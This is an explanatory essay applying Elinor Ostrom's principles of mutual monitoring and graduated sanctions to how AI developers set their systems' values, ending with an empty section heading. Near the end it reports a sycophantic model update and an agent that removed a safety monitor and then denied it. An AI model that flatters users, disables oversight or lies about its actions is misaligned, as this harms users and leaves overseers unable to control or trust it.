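# Monitoring and graduated sanctions for the values AI developers build into their systems

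## What are mutual monitoring and graduated sanctions?

Mutual monitoring and graduated sanctions are two practices that help groups enforce their own rules without an outside authority. Under mutual monitoring, the people bound by a rule watch one another or pay a monitor who answers to them. Under graduated sanctions, a first or minor offence brings a small penalty, and serious or repeated offences bring larger ones. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) identified both practices in communities that had shared water, pasture or forest for centuries. Other scholars have since applied her ideas to software, data and, most recently, artificial intelligence. The companies that build AI systems decide what those systems will say, refuse, favour and encourage, but it is not obvious who monitors these decisions or what happens to a company that makes them badly.

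### Ostrom's two principles

Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and groundwater basins. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to anyone else. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share such a resource will ruin it, because a herder who adds an animal to a common pasture keeps the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the damage. Many policy analysts concluded that these resources needed either state control or private ownership. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, described villages and irrigation communities that had relied on neither and had governed themselves successfully, in one Spanish case for at least 550 years. She called the people who draw on a shared resource, such as herders, fishers and irrigators, "appropriators".

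She first looked for specific rules that the successful groups shared, but found none. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalled spending weeks rereading cases and redoing statistics before looking for more general regularities. She then compared the successes with the failures, since a feature found in both could not explain why some groups succeeded. From this she drew up eight "design principles", which she called "quite speculative" in 1990 and which other researchers have since tested.

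Under Ostrom's Principle 4, monitors "actively audit CPR conditions and appropriator behavior" (CPR is short for common-pool resource) and "are accountable to the appropriators or are the appropriators". So a monitor checks both the state of the resource and the conduct of its users, and is either one of those users or someone they can question, correct or replace. In 2009 she restated the principle a little more loosely, requiring only that monitors be "at least partially accountable to the users".

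Under Principle 5, appropriators who break the working rules "are likely to be assessed graduated sanctions", which depend on "the seriousness and context of the offense". These sanctions come from other appropriators, officials accountable to them, or both.

The other six principles call for clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that suit local conditions, a say for most users in changing those rules, quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, governments that let the group organise itself, and, in large systems, nested layers of organisation.

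### Water turns and sake fines

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, get little rain and take water from shared canals in a fixed order. When the water reaches a farm, the farmer opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, as long as he wastes none. If he is not ready, he has to wait for the next rotation. So he works near the canal as his turn approaches, where he can easily see what the farmers ahead of him are doing.

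In irrigation rotations generally, Ostrom argued, farmers monitor each other without being asked, as a by-product of wanting their own water. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to run over and the next farmer would like to start early, but the presence of each deters the other.

The Valencian farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol each canal under an elected chief, the syndic, who must own and farm land on that canal. A syndic who handles the water unfairly can lose the job. Anyone with a complaint against a neighbour, a ditch-rider or a syndic can take it to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The court hears cases without lawyers, in front of many onlookers, and the syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision.

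Surviving records from Castellón, a Spanish irrigation community with nearly the same structure, list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486, more than one a day. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimated that the town's roughly 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 in all. The records show about 200 such thefts, a rate of 0.8 per cent. The guards must have missed some, but even if the true figure was four times as high, farmers passed up about 97 per cent of their chances to steal.

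The fines came to a few pennies at most, although the rules allowed much more. They varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. Those factors don't include the offender's record, so Castellón is good evidence for close monitoring and mild penalties but weaker evidence for penalties that increase with repeat offences.

Sanctions were more clearly graduated in the Japanese mountain villages that the political scientist Margaret McKean studied, and whose history Ostrom drew on. These villages opened their common land only at set times, so anyone caught there at other times was plainly breaking the rules. Most villages hired "detectives" who patrolled daily on horseback, in pairs. In some villages all the eligible men took turns at the job, and one village let anybody report a violation.

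A detective dealt with an occasional offence quietly. He could demand cash or sake from the offender and keep it for his own entertainment. The offender also lost what he had gathered and had to pay the village to get his horse and equipment back. Beyond that, the written codes set increasingly severe penalties, depending on the offender's past behaviour, the seriousness of the offence and his willingness to make amends. The final penalties were ostracism and banishment.

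A retired detective from the village of Hirano told McKean that he once came upon thirty intruders, including the heads of some leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable trellises before the official opening day. They believed that the headman had set the date too late and that they would lose their crops if they waited. The village still fined them, but it took the fine as a donation to the school instead of the usual sake. The intruders were openly disputing the rule rather than cheating on it, and the village seems to have found a penalty that upheld the rule without treating them as thieves.

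### Why people keep a costly rule

In a dry year, a farmer who obeys rules like these may see his crop suffer while he waits his turn and water runs past his gate. Ostrom explained why he waits using an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had asked why people pay taxes. Levi called taxpaying "quasi-voluntary compliance" because most taxpayers choose to pay, in that nobody is forcing them at that moment, but they know that the state punishes the evaders it catches. They keep paying as long as they think that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other people are paying too. On this view, enforcement deters people who are tempted to cheat and reassures everyone else that they are not being taken advantage of.

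In Levi's theory, a ruler normally enforces the rules. The communities Ostrom studied had no outside authority present enough to enforce them from day to day, so she faced a well-known objection to the idea that members could do it themselves. Monitoring takes effort and punishing people is unpleasant, while the whole group shares the benefits. A self-interested person should therefore leave both jobs to others, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody does them.

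Ostrom replied that monitoring takes less effort and brings monitors more benefit than the objection assumes. Under arrangements such as the water rotation, watching others takes very little effort. Monitors also gain standing in the community, and in several of her cases they kept part of the fines. They gain information as well. A farmer who is willing to follow the rules only if most of his neighbours do needs to know what they are doing. If he looks and finds no cheating, he learns that he can safely go on complying. Ostrom saw this as a benefit, whereas under the older theory his effort would have been wasted.

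This willingness does not depend on perfect compliance. In the field, Ostrom did not see the collapse that many formal models assumed, in which a single violation leads everybody to abandon the agreement in order to punish the offender. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one of McKean's villages was taking wood illegally. The inspectors kept quiet because they felt sorry for their neighbours and were confident that the trouble would pass before it did lasting harm. In Shiwa, another Japanese village, all the adult men instead patrolled the dikes every night during a severe drought and watched one another, because a single broken dike could do serious damage to other farmers and the guards were as tempted as anyone else. It seems that a group can tolerate less cheating when a single violation can do more damage.

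### Many centres of decision

Irrigators can watch one another across a field, but larger systems need organisations to do the monitoring. Ostrom and her colleagues used the term polycentric governance for an arrangement in which many centres of decision, none of them supreme, adjust to one another under shared rules. The *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) lists monitoring and sanctioning among the jobs that specialised units do in such a system.

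Multiple centres of decision do not necessarily work together. In a 1961 passage that McGinnis quotes, Vincent Ostrom (Elinor's husband), Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren treat whether they do as an empirical question. The centres may take one another into account, in which case they form a system, or they may act independently.

### From irrigation to AI

AI developers face many such centres, among them regulators, courts, app stores, journalists, researchers and rival firms. The conduct at issue is value conduct, meaning what a developer does in deciding how its AI system treats contested or harmful matters. It includes the rules the developer writes, the training and instructions it uses, and the behaviour it ships. One company might train a chatbot on its users' approval and end up with one that flatters them and praises their worst plans. Another might give its chatbot instructions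 that slant its answers on political questions. A third might release an image generator that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. In each case the developer's decisions produced the result, even if the developer did not want it.

The comparison with irrigation is loose. The water that one farmer takes is gone for the next, while a flattering chatbot does not use anything up as obviously. It is also debatable whether the appropriators would be the developers or the people who live with their systems. But developers, like farmers, can lose out by holding back when others do not. If flattery keeps customers, a company that trains it out of its chatbot may lose them to a competitor that leaves it in. The company's willingness to hold back will then depend, like the farmer's, on whether it believes that the others are holding back too.

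Recent attempts to apply Ostrom's principles to AI have started from other problems. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) classifies institutions that hold AI resources in common, such as data cooperatives, publicly funded computing centres and openly built models. He pairs each of five kinds of resource (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with each of Ostrom's eight principles and grades the forty combinations on a four-point scale. He interprets monitoring as transparency, meaning that people should be able to audit where data came from, how a model behaves, and how much computing power and energy it uses.

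He rates monitoring as strong for models and computing power, but graduated sanctions as among the least developed parts of the field. He gives the example of hospitals that train a model jointly, each on its own patient records, and share only the resulting updates. If one hospital sends in corrupted updates, the others can do little except expel it, which is the most severe sanction in Ostrom's scheme, because they lack the milder ones that should come first.

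Garrido-Merchán presents the grades as a qualitative judgement, and the good grade for monitoring of models should be interpreted with care. It rests partly on tools such as model cards, which describe a model's intended use, training data, test results and known limitations. Developers usually write these cards about their own products. The cards give a monitor useful information, but Ostrom's fourth principle also requires a monitor who is accountable to the people concerned.

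Two other works apply the rules to AI systems themselves. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) considers companies in which AI agents make decisions alongside people. He treats Ostrom's principles as "alignment operators", institutional mechanisms that promote cooperation by changing how agents interact. His worked example applies graduated sanctions to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither cheats than if both do.

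*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that many AI agents maintain together. Penalties for an agent that breaks the rules start with a warning and escalate to limits on how fast it can act, suspension of its privileges and eventually a ban. Some agents keep no memory from one session to the next, a problem the Japanese detectives never had, so warning them has no lasting effect. Slowing them down still limits the harm they can do, and the protocol also holds each agent's operator to account. But the operator is often not the company that trained the model, and penalizing one agent doesn't change that company's value conduct.

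## Why start with a small penalty, and does the evidence show that it works?

### When breaking a rule does not pay

Penalties deter people who weigh what they would gain from breaking a rule against what they would probably lose. If G is the gain, p is the chance that someone catches the offender, and F is the penalty, then breaking the rule does not pay when

p × F > G

*Strike one hundred to educate one*, an experimental study of collective punishment, applies this condition to a game in which players put tokens into a common pool. A central authority requires each player to contribute at least ten tokens and fines those it catches giving less. Players get back only part of the value of each token they contribute, so they gain by withholding tokens. If they get back half, withholding all ten tokens saves five, and an authority that catches one cheat in four must set the fine above 20.

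In the formula, detection and severity are interchangeable. A fine of 20 with a one-in-four chance of detection deters as well as a fine of 500 with a one-in-a-hundred chance, and the heavier fine needs far fewer monitors. On this reasoning, a group that wants to save money should watch rarely and punish harshly. The irrigators of Castellón did the opposite: they monitored closely and charged fines of a few pennies. Modern research gives their approach some support. Technion Canada reports that researchers at three Israeli universities, led by Kinneret Teodorescu, found that frequent mild punishment was the most effective method.

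### Reasons for starting low

The formula assumes that offenders break the rule on purpose, but people also misread rules, miscount days and forget. A group that ruins someone for an honest mistake loses a member who would have complied from then on. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) contrasts graduated sanctions with the "grim trigger" of game theory, a strategy under which one breach ends cooperation for good. If monitors sometimes misjudge what they see, a grim trigger will eventually end cooperation even among people who all keep the rule, whereas a small first penalty leaves room to correct the error.

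Monitors also accuse innocent people. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) notes that theoretical studies of criminal law cite wrongful conviction as one reason to punish repeat offenders more heavily. A single accusation may be bad luck, but several in a row are much less likely to be. A group that saves heavy penalties for repeat offenders therefore uses them mostly on people who deserve them.

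Harsh penalties can also cause resentment. *Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which badly justified or abusive punishment made enforcement seem illegitimate and weakened people's own motives for complying. In the successful communities that Ostrom and others studied, enforcers typically gave a warning and a hearing first, and penalised people only if they persisted. DeCaro and colleagues argue that this reduces animosity and therefore the temptation to punish out of revenge.

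Finally, a small penalty shows the offender that someone is watching and that the group means to apply the rule. The group also learns about the offender, who was probably careless or misinformed if they stop after a warning, and is probably breaking the rule on purpose if they continue.

### A worked example

Suppose two companies each release ten products under the same rule. One breaks the rule every time, and monitors catch half of its breaches. The other never breaks the rule, but monitors wrongly accuse it over 5 per cent of its products. With a flat penalty of 60 per finding, the offender pays for five breaches on average, or 300. The compliant company pays for half a false accusation on average, or 30.

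Replacing the flat penalty with a ladder would punish the offender more and the honest company less. Suppose the ladder charges 10 for the first offence, 40 for the second and 120 for each later one. An offender caught exactly five times pays 10, then 40, then 120 three times, for a total of 410. Because the number of catches varies, the offender's average is about 411. The honest company pays only about 9 on average, because it has a 60 per cent chance of never being accused and a 32 per cent chance of being accused just once.

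False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a company that keeps the rule still pays some penalties. Under the flat penalty, breaking the rule costs 270 more than keeping it, or 27 per release. Under the ladder, it costs 402 more, or about 40 per release. A company that gains 35 from each breach would therefore profit from breaking the rule under the flat penalty but lose money under the ladder.

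Graduated sanctions do better because repeated accusations are stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose that one company in ten is a persistent offender, and that monitors are ten times as likely to accuse an offender as an honest company. After one accusation, the odds of guilt are 10 to 9, barely better than even. If monitors accuse the same company for three releases in a row, and their mistakes are independent, the odds rise to 1,000 to 9.

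The ladder is weak against a company that wants to break the rule only once. That company faces an even chance of paying 10, an expected cost of 5, and the higher steps don't deter it. If a single breach can bring a large gain or do great damage, the group needs to start with a larger penalty. This is one reason Ostrom's fifth principle refers to the seriousness of an offence as well as repetition.

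Everything above assumes that whoever imposes a penalty knows about the earlier ones. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* defines a graduated sanction as a penalty that rises with the running total of a person's past breaches. Harré likewise gives each player in his model a counter of past defections, which can shrink over time so that the group forgets old offences. Both schemes need a shared record of earlier offences, available to everyone who imposes penalties. Without one, every offence counts as the first, and the persistent offender pays 10 five times, or 50 in all. Any company that gains more than 4.50 per release then profits from breaking the rule.

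In a middle case, five bodies are equally likely to catch a breach, and each keeps its own record without sharing it. The offender then pays about 136, a third of what it would pay under a shared record, because each body has usually caught it only once or twice.

| Arrangement | Persistent offender pays | Honest company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty of 60 | 300 | 30 |
| Ladder, shared record | 411 | 9 |
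| Ladder, five separate records | 136 | 6 |
| Ladder, no record | 50 | 5 |

AI developers answer to many bodies that do not necessarily share information, so their situation may be closer to the bottom half of the table than to the top.

### Evidence from real communities

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) carried out the broadest test of Ostrom's principles in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They collected 91 studies that had evaluated the principles, explicitly or implicitly, and took from them 77 cases of communities managing a forest, fishery, pasture or irrigation system. For each case they recorded whether management had succeeded over the long term and whether each principle was present, leaving a blank where the information was missing or unclear. They also split the monitoring principle in two, recording separately whether there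 were monitors and whether those monitors were users or answered to users.

| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Strength of association (phi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) | 0.59 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.79 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 0.40 |

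Phi works much like a correlation coefficient, with 0 meaning no association and 1 a perfect one. All three associations are statistically significant. Accountable monitoring had the strongest support of any condition that Cox and colleagues examined, although only ten of the cases lacked it. Graduated sanctions ranked near the bottom. Seven communities that had them failed, and four succeeded without them.

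These counts cannot show that graduated sanctions cause success. Communities whose members trust one another may find it easier both to look after a forest and to punish first offenders lightly. Cox and colleagues cite Frances Cleaver's work on water management in western Zimbabwe, where people preferred negotiating a consensus to imposing sanctions. The village that managed its water best also stood out for its farming, other joint activities and social life. Cox and colleagues also tested each principle on its own, so their figures cannot separate the effect of graduated sanctions from the effect of the monitoring that usually accompanies them.

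Causation can also run the other way. In a study of 95 community forests in India that Cox and colleagues discuss, Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition than forests without them. They concluded that villagers hire guards and impose more fines when a forest is already in poor condition.

The review gives little sign that researchers who admire Ostrom read her principles into successful cases. Support for the principles averaged 3.60 out of 5 in studies that set out to test them and 3.97 in studies that never mentioned them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

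A community's written penalties may also differ from the ones it applies. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the successful one strictly applied them. *Institutional multiplexity*, a study of shared water points in Namibia, compared 21 communities and found that all of them had written graduated sanctions for members who refused to pay their contributions. Non-payment caused conflict in all of them. A government handbook had advised the communities to decide on fines, so the similarity between their documents may reflect the handbook as much as local practice.

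The most direct challenge to Ostrom's fifth principle is *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021), a study that coded the surviving rules of 24 Dutch, Spanish and English commons, many of which had lasted for centuries. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried any penalty. Graduated penalties were rarer still, with a ratio of 0.07 in the Netherlands, 0.01 in Spain and 0.00 in England. Spanish commons more often varied the penalty with the circumstances, such as whether the offence happened at night or who committed it.

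When these communities did write a ladder, it could look much like the one in the worked example. In 1806 the Dutch common of Raalterwoold set the fine for collecting manure at 2 gulden for a first offence, 6 for a second and 12 for any later one. In 1621 the common of Exel fined members 6 stuivers for each sheep over their allowance, doubled the fine for a second offence, and left the penalty for a third to be decided.

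De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom had suggested. That seems right for written rules, but informal penalties leave little trace in archives. A Japanese detective who took a bottle of sake and let the offender go would not have shown up in data like theirs. They also chose commons that had lasted, so they had no short-lived ones for comparison. Their findings are good evidence that a commons can survive for centuries without written graduated sanctions, but they do not show whether graduated sanctions help.

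### Evidence from experiments and models

Experiments can separate cause from effect more cleanly, but they use artificial groups. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom reported that anonymous players who could not communicate overharvested a shared resource in the laboratory, while players who could talk face to face did not. In 1992 she, James Walker and Roy Gardner let players in such a game pay a fee to fine one another. Players who could not communicate fined each other readily, but the fees and fines cancelled out much of what they gained by harvesting less. Groups that could talk and choose their own system of penalties did far better and seldom had to use it.

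DeCaro and colleagues ran a more recent experiment in which 288 students shared a simulated resource for real money. Some groups began with neither communication nor penalties, some with both, and some with penalties alone, which the researchers expected to lead to abuse. Half the groups later received guidance that prompted them to discuss whether and why to use penalties. With this guidance, groups that had seen penalties misused learned to coordinate and restrain their use, and cooperated better. Groups without guidance tended to keep their early misconceptions and either gave up on penalties or used them crudely. The experiment tested guided discussion of penalties as a whole, so it cannot show how much a mild first penalty contributes by itself.

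*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) directly compared strict penalties with penalties that depended on a player's history of offences. Some laboratory groups chose their system, while the experimenters imposed one on the others. Graduated penalties worked better in the long term, and the results partly supported the idea that chosen systems work better than imposed ones. We would expect a delayed advantage from the worked example, where an offender's total graduated penalties do not exceed the total flat penalties until the fourth offence.

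Mathematical models give more mixed results, partly because modellers use "graduated" to mean different things. Yoh Iwasa and Joung-Hun Lee (2013) modelled fines that grow with the size of an offence. According to the summary in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024), such fines work best when false reports are rare and people differ in how strongly they respond to differences in payoffs. Fines that grow with repetition also depend on accuracy, because a ladder protects innocent people from occasional errors but frequent errors move them up to larger fines. If monitors in the worked example wrongly accused the honest company 30 per cent of the time, it would pay about 185 under the ladder and 180 under the flat penalty.

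Shimao and Nakamaru also tied penalties to the size of the offence. They simulated 2,500 players over a million generations and found that graduated punishment produced more cooperation when players met at random, but strict punishment produced more when players always met the same neighbours. In their model, punishment makes a player more likely to die, and when a player dies, a neighbour's offspring takes the empty place. Players can therefore benefit from punishing a neighbour in a way that has no obvious equivalent among irrigators, so the result for fixed neighbours may not apply to them.

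*Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) models a penalty that rises with the number of free riders in a group, regardless of their past behaviour. When the risk of collective disaster was low, graduated fines more than tripled the groups' success compared with fixed fines, if the contributions that paid for enforcement were also graduated. Graduated fines alone increased cooperation but did little to get players to pay for enforcement.

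In simulations by Zosh and colleagues, a ruler tried out different fines on players who learned from experience. The ruler arrived at graduated fines when the money was lost to the group and players generalised from one choice to similar ones. When the ruler could return the money to the players, very harsh fines worked better because they deterred people at no net cost to the group. Simulated voters reduced overuse fairly well, but they fined too heavily and did not settle on graduated sanctions.

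Most of these studies assume that somebody sets the schedule of penalties. When nobody does, penalties may not match the seriousness of the offence. In the field experiment *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, passengers felt more strongly about a large violation than a small one and thought it deserved a sterner reprimand. But they confronted the offender at almost the same rate in both cases, between 14 and 15 per cent of the time. Public disapproval may therefore not produce graduated penalties, since each critic decides separately whether to speak up.

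### The enforcement pyramid

Government regulators can coordinate penalties more easily than bystanders can. The best-known scheme for doing so is the enforcement pyramid that the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Most enforcement happens at the wide base, where a regulator tries to persuade a company to comply. If the company keeps resisting, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It moves back down the pyramid when the company cooperates.

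Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion depends on the possibility of a severe penalty, because companies listen to a polite request more readily if they know what could follow. But a regulator whose only penalty is closing a company down will rarely dare to use it, and companies know that. Steps between persuasion and closure make the threat believable because the regulator can take each one without provoking a crisis.

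There is a limit to how severe the heaviest penalty can be. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* explains this limit for groups that have no outside enforcer. A member will accept a fine only if paying it and staying is better than leaving, so the group's heaviest penalty can leave the offender no worse off than if he had left. A national regulator has a similar problem with a foreign company that would rather give up the country's market than comply, because the company's need for that market limits how heavy a penalty the regulator can impose.

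The main objection to the pyramid is that moving up it takes time and repeated contact. A regulator that meets a company once every few years may never get beyond the first warning, and several regulators that each meet it once may all send the same warning. Critics, including the legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, add that a regulator controlling a potentially catastrophic risk may need to go straight to the upper levels. Defenders can answer that regulators should normally start at the bottom but can start higher when a first offence is grave. This answer handles catastrophic risks reasonably well, but it does not help a regulator that lacks repeated contact or does not know what other enforcers have done.

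### Five tests of graduation

Together, Ostrom's work and that of Ayres and Braithwaite suggest five tests for whether a set of penalties is graduated, though neither includes a checklist. The tests can also be applied to the penalties that AI developers face.

1. **A known rule.** The developer could have known beforehand that the conduct was out of bounds. Otherwise a first penalty comes as a surprise, and others learn little from it about what to avoid.
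2. **Likely detection.** Monitors have a good chance of noticing a breach. Mild penalties deter very little without this.
3. **A mild first step.** A minor first offence brings a warning or a small penalty, which leaves room for mistakes and false accusations. A grave offence can start higher.
4. **A rise with seriousness and repetition.** Worse or repeated conduct brings heavier penalties, up to a top step that the developer believes someone would use. The bodies that impose penalties need a shared record to tell a repeat offence from a first one.
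5. **A way back.** Penalties ease once the developer has mended its conduct, so that it still has something to gain by complying.

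## Which rules can a developer break when it decides what its AI values?

Penalties can rise with repeated offences only if people agree on what counts as an offence. A Japanese detective could count a villager's offences because everyone knew when the common land was open. Suppose newspapers criticise a chatbot for flattering its users one month and for refusing to discuss an election the next. Its developer may have offended twice, once or not at all, depending on which of these, if either, a rule covers, and whose rule it is.

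A developer can break four kinds of rule when it decides what its AI values. The first kind is rules it sets for itself, often in a behaviour specification, which is a published statement of how a model should act. The second is rules set by customers and by gatekeepers, which are private firms, such as app stores, whose services a developer needs to reach its users. The third is law, and the fourth is the public's unwritten expectations.

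| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who can change it | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written rules | The developer | The developer alone, at any time | The model or the company departs from the published text |
| Gatekeepers' and customers' terms | An app store, cloud host, payment processor or large buyer | The gatekeeper alone, or both parties to a negotiated contract | Conduct that the gatekeeper or customer judges to be outside the terms |
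| Law | Legislatures and regulators | Legislatures and regulators, and courts through interpretation | Conduct that a regulator or court finds unlawful |
| Public expectations | Nobody | Nobody in particular, though opinion shifts | Conduct that enough people object to |

Laws cover only some of the choices a developer makes about its AI's values. Many countries punish people who make sexual images of others without consent, and most forbid companies to mislead consumers, but few laws deal specifically with flattery. Public expectations cover far more, though people often discover them only after someone has breached them. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. Hardly anyone would have thought to write a rule against such pictures beforehand, but Google agreed with its critics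 that they were wrong. On subjects that divide the public, such as abortion or gun control, there may be no shared expectation to breach.

### What developers have written for themselves

OpenAI calls its behaviour specification the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented a first draft with three broad objectives, six rules and ten default behaviours. The current edition dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the edition's five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

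The Spec ranks instructions by their authority. Hard rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving children, rank highest, and neither users nor outside software developers can override them. Most of the other rules are defaults that users and these developers can change. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives the example of objectivity. The model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and it should not guess that a user wants a particular view. A one-sided answer therefore breaks the Spec unless somebody asked for it, and a journalist who sees only a screenshot of the answer can't tell whether anybody did.

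Anthropic takes a different approach with its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, sets out the values and character it hopes to give the model. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. For most other situations, it explains which considerations matter and leaves Claude to weigh them. *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026), a critical article about the people who shape Claude's ethics, describes the 84-page document as an attempt to instil "good judgment" rather than hard-code a list of rules.

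It is harder to show that a model has breached a standard when the standard asks it to balance values. A critic can prove that a model broke a prohibition by showing that it did the forbidden thing, but if the model is supposed to balance honesty against kindness, the critic has to show that it balanced them badly, and reasonable people may disagree about that. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the latest edition of the Model Spec has, if anything, widened the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

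Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude, which is also a problem for outside critics. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany argues that if Anthropic thought the public would find the text inaccessible, it should have produced a version better suited to them.

Other large developers have published less about how their models should behave. Google's short policy guidelines for its Gemini app list kinds of output that Gemini should avoid, such as instructions for self-harm. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models is mostly about what users may not do with them, so users can break it much more easily than Meta can. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

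xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. A system prompt is text that a company places ahead of every conversation to steer the model. A published prompt is in one way better evidence than a specification, because it contains the instructions actually in use instead of a description of the company's aims. But it reveals nothing about how the company trained the model, and xAI can replace it within minutes. It also isn't a promise. If Grok's prompt changes tomorrow, xAI has not broken its word, because it never undertook to keep the old one.

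### Does a specification bind the company?

Most statements in a behaviour specification are instructions to the model, but some are commitments about what the company itself will do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. OpenAI says it will not use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, and that it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent in the app that does them no good.

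Some commitments are much easier to check than others. In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed "red-line principles" for its consumer products. One is that customisation and localisation "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level", except where the law requires it. Objectivity is one of the protected principles, so a researcher could put the same political question to ChatGPT from several countries and look for unexplained differences in slant. Another red line is that "people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information from our models". OpenAI could defend almost any behaviour under this principle by adjusting what counts as easy, trustworthy and safety-critical. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in the 2026 edition.

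OpenAI encourages outside developers who build on its models to follow these commitments but does not require it, although its separate usage policies still apply. The same slanted answer could therefore break a commitment in ChatGPT but comply with OpenAI's rules in another company's app.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not present the Model Spec and the constitution as contracts with users. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Both documents do constrain people inside the companies. OpenAI's staff use the Spec in training and evaluation, and Anthropic gives the constitution final authority over its other guidelines for Claude. But if senior managers ignored either document, users would have no obvious way to make them follow it.

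The companies can also rewrite the text. Any employee at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Members of the public can comment but have no vote. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also expects its constitution to change over time.

Ostrom's irrigators also wrote their own rules, so self-written rules are not a defect in themselves. But no single farmer could change the rotation without persuading neighbours who would lose water if he gained it. An AI developer can loosen its specification without the agreement of its competitors or the people who use its products.

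OpenAI says that publishing its rules constrains it by forcing it to make changes openly. This argument has some merit, since critics can't detect a change to a rule that was never published. But OpenAI also says that when training accidentally produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, it treats the conflict as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sensible if the rule was bad, but a developer that has broken a good rule may also prefer to change the rule.

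Publishing changes helps only if somebody reads them. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would not write a blog post about every update, though it keeps dated editions online. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 edition with its predecessor and found that OpenAI had moved the principle about controlling side effects, such as deleting a user's files, from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. The move may make little practical difference, and OpenAI's changelog listed it. He also found that OpenAI had removed the separate sections on loving humanity and being curious. OpenAI said its cuts retired style guidance, but he objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

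Anthropic publishes each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, with a marked-up copy that makes versions easier to compare. Readers still have to follow frequent changes, since three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic also has a policy for reporting noncompliance that protects staff from retaliation.

### When a model breaks its maker's rule

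In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their makers' published specifications, cites the update as an example of a model not following its specification.

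The model broke the rule, but it is less clear that OpenAI did. The company had never promised perfect compliance, and no developer can foresee every answer its model will give. But OpenAI chose what to train and what to release. The company later said that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it went ahead because other tests looked good.

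The fairest approach is probably to judge the company by how it handled the discrepancy. A developer that tests for a known problem, finds it late and fixes it quickly has committed a minor offence, if any, but one that knows its model keeps breaking a published rule and does nothing for months has in effect chosen the behaviour. This fits Ostrom's fifth principle, under which sanctions depend partly on the context of the offence.

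Whether the company disclosed the discrepancy itself also matters. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. If critics punish a company as harshly for reporting such an incident as for hiding one, it has less reason to report the next.

### When a model follows a rule that people object to

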